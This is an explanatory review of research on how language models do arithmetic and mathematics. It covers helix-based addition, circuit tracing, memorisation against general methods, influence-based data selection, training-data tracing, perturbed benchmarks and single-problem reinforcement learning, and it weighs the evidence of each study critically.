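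Earlier training can also make a method easier to learn without supplying any examples of it. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The code-trained model solved 130 of the test problems, and the other solved 26. Yet removing the code traces from the arithmetic phase hurt performance no more than removing random blocks. These results could help explain why code was so prominent in the influence rankings for the Command R models, although a single pair of small models is limited evidence.

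### How larger models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked inside three larger models, with 6 to 8 billion weights, to see how they add two numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate, Llama3.1-8B, got 98% of the sums right.

They found that all three models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, like height along a spring. The others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, much as the small networks combined rotations.

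The circle that repeats every 100 numbers shows roughly how large a sum is, and the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit. On the first circle, each unit is a turn of 3.6°. For the sum 36 + 59, the turns are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so a small error would give the wrong answer. On the second circle, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 and 59 have the same positions as 6 and 9, at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, or one full turn and 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

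To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of them, GPT-J, on a different sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those the helix predicts for the first number in the original sum. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.21 points at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations from the original sum. Activations predicted by a smooth curve with no circles raised it by only 3.09.

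The helix explained other operations less completely. For multiplication by 1.5, it recovered 5.16 of 7.86 points, while a general-purpose compression of the activations recovered 6.65. The helix also did worse than that compression on whole-number division and on a very simple equation. The models seem to use some additional structure for these tasks, which fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that different types of mathematics mostly had different influential documents.

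Other research traces the steps behind a single answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace part of a model with a component that is easier to interpret and trained to imitate the original, then graph how its parts lead to the output. Anthropic's researchers used this approach on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and found two main pathways for 36 + 59.

One pathway estimates the size of the sum. It detects a number in the thirties and a number close to 60, which together make something in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits. It detects a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. The model needs both pathways to get the answer. If the first places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The graph describes the imitation and may miss parts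 of the real model, but the division into rough size and last digit closely matches what the helix suggests for other models.

### Procedure or partial lookups?

The step from "ends in 6 and ends in 9" to "ends in 5" looks like a stored fact. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) goes further and describes a model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules in individual neurons. One such neuron responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and most strongly favours the answer 5. Many of these rules together can produce the right answer even if each is too vague to determine it alone.

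A set of rules like this still counts as a procedure because it applies to many problems. A table of last digits has 100 entries, and each entry gives the last digit for 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The written addition taught in school also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums.

The stored parts do change how the method depends on training data, because each entry in the table is a fact with a very large number of sources. A model can learn that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5 from 36 + 59, but also from 16 + 29 or 86 + 9. Removing every document with the sum 36 + 59 would leave 99 other sums from which it could learn the same entry, and another 100 with the digits reversed. Removing all of these too might leave a model unable to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 but still able to add other numbers correctly. A model that only rotated numbers around a circle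 would not have this gap.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same three models as Nikankin and colleagues and described them differently, but the two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is a narrow rule when viewed alone, but it could also be one of many neurons that read the position on a circle. The descriptions differ most clearly in their predictions about new cases, and neither study removed training data to test those predictions.

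Models can also calculate correctly without giving the correct answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and trained simple classifiers on its activations just before the answer. On a set of sums, half of which the model got wrong, the classifiers identified the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. The activations also contain the numbers to be added, so the classifiers might have done the addition themselves. But a classifier trained on an early layer, where those numbers were already readable, could not predict the correct sum well. Sun and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer and sometimes fails to use it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a method, just as it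 is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored a fact.

### When a model stores the table instead

A model with enough capacity to memorise a small table of answers may never learn the method behind it. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four models on the 200 sums and differences of single digits, except for the four problems that combine 5 and 7. They then tested the models on each of the omitted problems ten times. They also trained the models separately on 50 sentences naming the capitals of countries.

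| Weights (arithmetic models) | Left-out problems right | Capitals right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest model couldn't store the capitals but solved arithmetic problems it had never seen. The larger models stored everything but solved none of the new problems. When Barron and White trained models on both tasks together, no model solved any of the new problems. Training the largest one for 1.5 million steps made no difference.

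The smallest model hadn't learned to add in general, though. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got no sums right and fewer than 5% of the differences. Its success with 5 and 7 amounts to filling four gaps in an otherwise complete table. The researchers also report each model's best score during training on a test that included the left-out problems. This favours a model that got those problems right only some of the time.

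The size of the table may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks needed only 60% of a table to learn the method at once. When Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 53, which gives only 2,809 sums, networks trained on 30% of them generalised only when weight decay was five times stronger than usual. They suggest that a smaller table is easier to memorise. Barron and White's table had 196 training problems, which a network with a few thousand weights can easily store.

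So the result is about a model's capacity relative to the number of different problems it is trained on, and it doesn't imply that large language models are worse at arithmetic. Lee and colleagues' 152-million-weight model was far bigger than any of these, but it was trained on millions of different problems and solved all 200 new ones. The result is most relevant to areas of mathematics where a large model has been trained on only a few distinct problems, many times each. Training does little to push the model towards a method there, because it has enough capacity to store the answers.

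### Which solutions help which problems

Fine-tuning makes it practical to find which examples improve a method a model already has. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to trace performance in mathematics and programming back to worked solutions written by stronger models. Difficult mathematics problems helped with both subjects, while easy programming tasks were the most useful for programming. A model can therefore learn something from a mathematical solution that also helps it write code, which goes beyond applying the same method to different numbers, as in a slope problem.

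The researchers then changed the mixture of training examples to match these findings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to only three more correct answers.

They also scored the influence of individual tokens. In mathematics, the most influential tokens were often words that connect the steps of an argument, while in programming they were more often part of the code's structure. Solutions that explored different approaches helped in both subjects. These features reflect how a solution proceeds more than any particular result, but they are also features of style.

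Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used influence scores to decide which training solutions to leave out. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a small, carefully chosen set of mathematical solutions and noted which test answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They scored each solution by its influence on both groups, removed the 10% that seemed to help least and harm most, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest.

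| Training solutions | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | Accuracy on OlympiadBench (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.6% | 5.0% |
| All | 77.2% | 6.9% |
| 10% removed at random | 78.4% | 8.7% |
| 10% removed by similarity to test questions (RDS+) | 80.2% | 8.8% |
| 10% removed by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% |

Choosing which tenth of the solutions to remove by influence gave the best result on GSM8K, but removing a random tenth also worked better than training on all of them. Since leaving out random solutions shouldn't normally help, differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they trained each version only once. Nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K came from fine-tuning on the solutions, and which tenth was left out mattered much less.

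The benefit of the selection also did not transfer to another model. When Humane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the solutions chosen with Llama, no selection method was consistently better than the others. The model already answered 95.4% of GSM8K correctly before fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement on that test, but no method was clearly best on the harder tests either. A solution's value seems to depend partly on the model that learns from it, as with the single blocks that Lee and colleagues ranked.

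Fine-tuning on mathematics also lowered Llama's accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, from 29.7% to 12.0% when it trained on all the solutions, and to 16.5% with the best selection. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a loss of scientific knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The model may often have failed to finish with an answer in the expected form, because it had learned to write long mathematical solutions.

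## When does mathematics depend on particular examples?

A model that has learned a general method can still depend on particular training examples. It may have stored the answer to a specific problem and repeat it whenever that problem comes up. It may calculate more accurately with numbers that were common in its training data. It may also use stored results, such as 7 * 8 = 56, as steps in a longer calculation. If the numbers in a problem change, a stored answer to the original problem is useless. The other two kinds of dependence make the model less accurate only if the new numbers or steps were rarer in its training data than the old ones.

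### Common and rare numbers

In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues compared models' arithmetic with their public training text in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. The models did better on problems whose numbers appeared often in that text. A method that worked equally well for all numbers wouldn't produce this pattern, so the models seem to have depended partly on frequent examples. But the result doesn't trace the effect to any single document. It also doesn't show that the models had stored the answers, because a number such as 24 is common partly because it appears in times and dates, not just in sums. If a model represents numbers as points on circles, as in the work on trigonometric addition, it may do better on common numbers because it places them more precisely. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect they showed is a poor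 guide to its size in current models.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for the effect of frequency at each token of a written solution. They took the model's 20 most probable candidates for that token and counted how often each one appeared in a similar context in a large training corpus. The token's score is the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts, so a score near 1 means that the order of the candidates by probability closely matches their order by count.

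They calculated this score for three kinds of context:

- The local score uses the words just before the token. It counts how often each candidate follows them in the corpus.
- The long-range score uses the five tokens in the question that most affect the model's choice. It counts how often each candidate appears together with them.
- The mid-range score does the same with the five most important tokens in the part of the solution that the model has already written.

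In one example, a model had to count how often the word "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The researchers conclude that "appearing 5" is a common sequence in the corpus and that the model followed it instead of counting.

They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on school word problems from GSM8K, on the bare formulas from those problems, and on counting and capitalisation tasks. They also made versions of these tasks with rarer content. For each wrong solution, a model trained to judge reasoning found the first faulty step, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step. The table shows which score was highest for those tokens.

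| Task | Version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Original | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| Word problems | Altered | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Formulas | Original | 52% | 19% | 30% |
| Formulas | Altered | 44% | 25% | 30% |
| Counting | Original | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Counting | Altered | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as local memorisation leading to "up to 67% of wrong tokens". Their procedure assigns every wrong token to whichever of the three sources has the highest score, so each row adds up to about 100% however weak the scores are. It has no category for errors that come from a failed calculation. The 67% therefore doesn't measure the share of errors that memorisation causes.

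A high score doesn't by itself indicate an error, either. Training teaches a language model to give common continuations a high probability, so its predictions will often follow the counts even when it calculates correctly. Correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones on the original mathematics problems, and the reverse was true only on the altered problems. The scores do help somewhat in locating errors. In faulty steps from word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong in 41 to 46% of cases, depending on the measure, compared with 13 to 16% for a token chosen at random.

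The altered problems were also harder. One alteration multiplies each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and adds another such prime, so that 4 might become 17 * 4 + 23 = 91. Others turn whole numbers into decimals or write them in binary. The model's accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but a person would also make more mistakes with larger numbers or binary arithmetic. The results suggest that the model relies partly on frequent sequences of words and numbers, but they can't establish how much of the drop came from rarity, and they don't link any error to a particular training example.

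A model can also copy a number in its solution from the text it has just written, without recalling a stored result or doing a new calculation. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three small models with 1 to 2 billion weights. When they solved GSM8K problems freely, their final answer matched the last number in their written working 96 to 97% of the time. Liu then took correct solutions and replaced the last number with a wrong one, leaving the earlier steps intact. Accuracy fell to 8% for two of the models and 1% for the third. When Liu instead cut the solution off before the answer appeared, accuracy was 40%, 18% and 6%, so the models could sometimes complete the calculation when there was no number to copy. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights were better at rejecting wrong numbers. For small models at least, searching the training data for a final answer may not show where it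 came from, because the model probably produced the number a few lines earlier.

### A calculation found word for word

If a model has stored the result of a calculation, the result should be somewhere in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that can look for it. OLMoTrace searches all the training data of an OLMo model for exact copies of parts of the model's answer. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The counts that Li and colleagues used for the 13-billion-weight version came from a different collection, Dolma 1.7, so they may only approximate what that model saw.)

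The search is fast because the system keeps a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a piece of an answer, it looks up where the piece would fall in the list and compares it with its two neighbours. It then keeps the matches made up of the longest and least common words and shows up to ten documents for each. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

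One of the examples is a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students in the United States. An OLMo model solved it correctly, and one step was to calculate the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10:

10! / (4! (10 - 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found this step, symbol for symbol, in the data from the later stages of training, so the model may have recalled the result instead of calculating it. If it did, it used the recalled result as one step in a longer method, since the match covers one line of the solution.

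But the match doesn't prove that the model copied the line, because anyone who writes out the standard formula for these two numbers and evaluates it correctly will produce nearly the same string. There are only 190 such calculations for choosing some but not all of a group of 2 to 20 things, and a large collection of solved problems probably contains most of them, so a model that calculated every one from scratch would still produce many exact matches.

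The line might also make no difference to the answer. Other documents may give the same result in another notation, and a model that knows the formula could calculate it as 5,040 / 24. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't interpret the documents as having a causal effect on the output. Ruis and colleagues found that a document can contain an arithmetic step without being among the most influential.

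A useful control would compare how often the model's solutions match the training data with how often solutions by people who had never seen that data match it. If the rates were equal, the matches would reflect the limited number of ways to write a correct step.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower on mean reciprocal rank than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem would break a match in the same way, so a model could adapt a solution from one training example line by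 line without leaving a long exact copy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that exact matching works well for memorised facts but can't explain how a model combined information from several sources when reasoning.

### Changing the problem

Researchers can also test for stored answers without access to the training data, by altering a problem and checking whether the model still solves it. Two projects made this approach well known in 2024. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Many models of the time did worse on the altered or new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals, although the strongest models lost little on GSM1k. School problems of this kind are now too easy to reveal much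 about stronger models.

*Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, applied the test to harder problems and newer models. They took 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME and 40 from the easier 2023 AMC. For each problem, they made three versions in different words, five translations, and three versions with different numbers, which need the same method but have a different answer.

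They gave these problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights and to DeepSeek-Math, an older model with 7 billion. For each, they tested the base model, a version they fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the developer's finished version. Each model attempted every reworded problem 16 times. A wording counts as solved in the table if at least one attempt was correct.

| Model | Stage | Solved in all three wordings | Solved in at least one | Share of solved problems that failed in some wording |
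|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Base | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Fine-tuned by the researchers | 58% | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Developer's version | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Base | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Fine-tuned by the researchers | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Developer's version | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | Base | 5% | 22% | 77% |
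| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | Fine-tuned by the researchers | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | Developer's version | 20% | 45% | 56% |

The finished Qwen3 models hardly depended on the wording. If they could solve a problem within 16 attempts, they could nearly always solve it in all three forms. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for problems with different numbers. This is stronger evidence against stored answers, because a model that had memorised the answer to the original problem could still be right after the problem was reworded or translated, but would be wrong after the numbers were changed.

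Either memorised wording or luck could produce the high failure rates for DeepSeek-Math and the base models. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording. In 16 attempts, it has a 56% chance of at least one success. It would solve all three wordings 18% of the time and at least one of them 91% of the time. By the measure in the table, 81% of the solved problems would fail in some wording, even though the wording made no difference. The measure therefore can't distinguish sensitivity to wording from weak ability, and only the low rates are easy to interpret.

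The timing of the problems supports the favourable reading of the Qwen3 results. Qwen released these models in 2025, so their training data can't have included the 2026 competition. Across the two AIME years, which Li and colleagues report together, the finished models got 56 to 57% of single attempts right and solved 90% of the problems at least once in 224 attempts at all the versions. The base models solved 47% and 55% with the same number of attempts.

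None of this rules out reliance on a particular worked solution. A model that had learned the solution to one problem could reuse its steps when only the numbers change. Such a procedure, learned from very few examples, would fall between a stored answer and a general method. Testing for it would require new problems that combine the same methods differently. The results also cover only small open models, and a larger model could both store more problems and learn more general methods.

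Li and colleagues also tested whether current techniques can detect memorised problems from a model's behaviour or its probabilities. They fine-tuned each base model on only 200 problems, repeated up to 20 times, and then tried to tell them apart from 200 problems the model had not seen. The methods based on probabilities ranked a training problem above an unseen one only 51 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the improvement over guessing may reflect differences between the two sets of problems, because the score for DeepSeek-Math was already about 65% before fine-tuning. If these methods can barely detect problems that a model has seen 20 times, a negative result for an ordinary model doesn't show that its test problems were absent from training.

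### Which weights arithmetic uses

A model might also use the same weights for arithmetic as for memorised text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by removing part of a model's weights and measuring which abilities got worse.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised passage rises sharply when the weights move in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so their curvature nearly disappears when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction looks flatter overall, even though the loss on that single passage is far more sensitive to it.

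The edit uses this difference:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model to estimate the curvature for each weight matrix to be edited. The estimate uses K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC.
2. Split the matrix into components along the directions that K-FAC supplies, each with its own average curvature.
3. Rank the components by curvature and keep those at the top until they account for 60% of the total. Set the rest to zero.

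Merullo and colleagues edited two of the matrices in each of three MLP layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. They calculated the edit without a list of memorised passages, though they used one to choose the layers and settings. The table gives the model's accuracy on some of their tests.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
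| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same TriviaQA questions with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

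Across the main groups of tests, the model kept 95 to 106% of its accuracy in logical reasoning, 74 to 86% in recalling facts and 66 to 74% in mathematics. It lost slightly more accuracy in mathematics than in factual recall, and almost none in logical reasoning. This goes against a simple division between recall and reasoning.

The damage could be narrow. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model kept the method for the word problem but lost the ability to do one of the sums. Three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and the model has to work out the last two numbers before adding all three. The edited model wrote exactly the same working as the original, including both multiplications, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

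General damage to the model doesn't explain the pattern. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with a method that switches off individual weights to suppress a given set of memorised passages. That method made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than their edit did, yet accuracy fell only to 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend especially on the low-curvature components.

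It is much less clear that these components contain stored sums. Their average curvature is low because most text doesn't use them, but a precise general method for addition would also have low average curvature, since ordinary web text has few calculations. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the components could hold a sophisticated structure, such as the circles found in research on addition, instead of memorised results or narrow rules. Calculation may also be easier to disrupt than logic, since a small error in a number makes the whole answer wrong.

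Their results for facts suggest a way to distinguish between the explanations. Common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, survived the edit almost unchanged, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to its original level. If the model stored sums individually, the edit should also damage common sums such as 20 + 30 less than rare ones of the same size. If it used a general mechanism, the edit should damage both about equally. The study shows that arithmetic and factual recall both use specialised parts of the network, but without that comparison it leaves open how many examples the model needed to learn those parts.

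### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning provides the most striking apparent exception to the idea that models need many examples to learn a method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on one mathematics problem and tested them on hundreds of others.

At each step, the model received 128 copies of the problem and wrote eight solutions for each. A program gave a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the expected one and 0 otherwise. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The training objective also included an entropy term, which encouraged the model to vary what it wrote.

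To choose the problem, the researchers first trained a model on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. Training on the best single problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on the whole set. The next table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests. The single problem is a geometry problem for the smallest model and an algebra problem for the other two.

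| Model | Before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The algebra problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where the pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. Before any training on the problem, the smallest model usually got every earlier step right, and 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to one decimal place. The expected answer in the dataset was 12.8, so the training program mostly rejected the more accurate answer.

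The model can hardly have learned competition mathematics from a problem it could already almost solve. The choice of problem also made little difference. Wang and colleagues trained the model on each of 14 problems separately, and the 12 whose expected answer it could reach each raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. The problem's subject was a poor predictor of which subjects improved. The model answered 66% of number theory questions correctly after training on one number theory problem, and 82% after training on one precalculus problem instead. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

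One problem was enough to improve a pretrained model, but no particular problem was necessary. "One example" also understates the amount of training. The model wrote 1,024 solutions at each step, and its best MATH-500 result with the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. It learned from its own varied solutions, not from a single text. Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100, but results on other problems kept improving long after that.

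Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason and that training elicited this ability. Their experiments with the training signal support this but suggest that part of the improvement was superficial. The table gives the smallest model's best MATH-500 result when trained on the sail problem with different training signals.

| Training signal | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
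| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for the dataset's answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for the more accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for a wrong answer the model could reach, 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for a wrong answer the model could never reach | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the entropy term | 63.4% |

Training with the entropy term alone gave the model no information about which solutions were right, but accuracy still rose by 27 points, about 70% of the improvement it made with the dataset's answer. Most of the gain therefore can't depend on learning the solution to the sail problem.

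Some of the gain probably came from the format of the answers. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer, so the test counted it as wrong whether or not the model could have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues say that better formatting may explain most of the gain for some training problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. For the sail problem, they find a further improvement that format doesn't explain. Rewarding the dataset's answer gave 11 points more than the entropy term alone, but better reasoning may not account for all of that difference, because the reward also favours solutions that finish with a readable answer.

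Format may also help explain Llama's small improvement. The version Wang and colleagues used had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it probably had fewer formatting mistakes to correct. The two Qwen models in the table were base models.

The other possible explanation is contamination. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5 models only the first part of MATH-500 problems and found that the models could often reproduce the rest word for word. The models could not do this for problems published after their release. If Qwen's training data included the test problems and their solutions, training on one problem may have made the model better at producing solutions it had memorized. Contamination is compatible with the idea that training elicits knowledge already stored in the model, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge is methods and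 how much is answers to particular test problems.

One of the six tests uses AIME problems from 2025, which appeared after the release of Qwen2.5-Math in 2024 and so can't have been in its original training data. Training on the sail problem raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on this test from 6.7% to 10.8%, the equivalent of going from 2 to about 3 correct answers out of 30. The model therefore improved on new problems too, but the gain on this test was small. AIME problems are also much harder than most of MATH-500, so comparing the gains on the two tests doesn't show how much contamination contributed. To measure that, researchers would need problems as easy as those in MATH-500 that no model could have seen before the single-problem training began.
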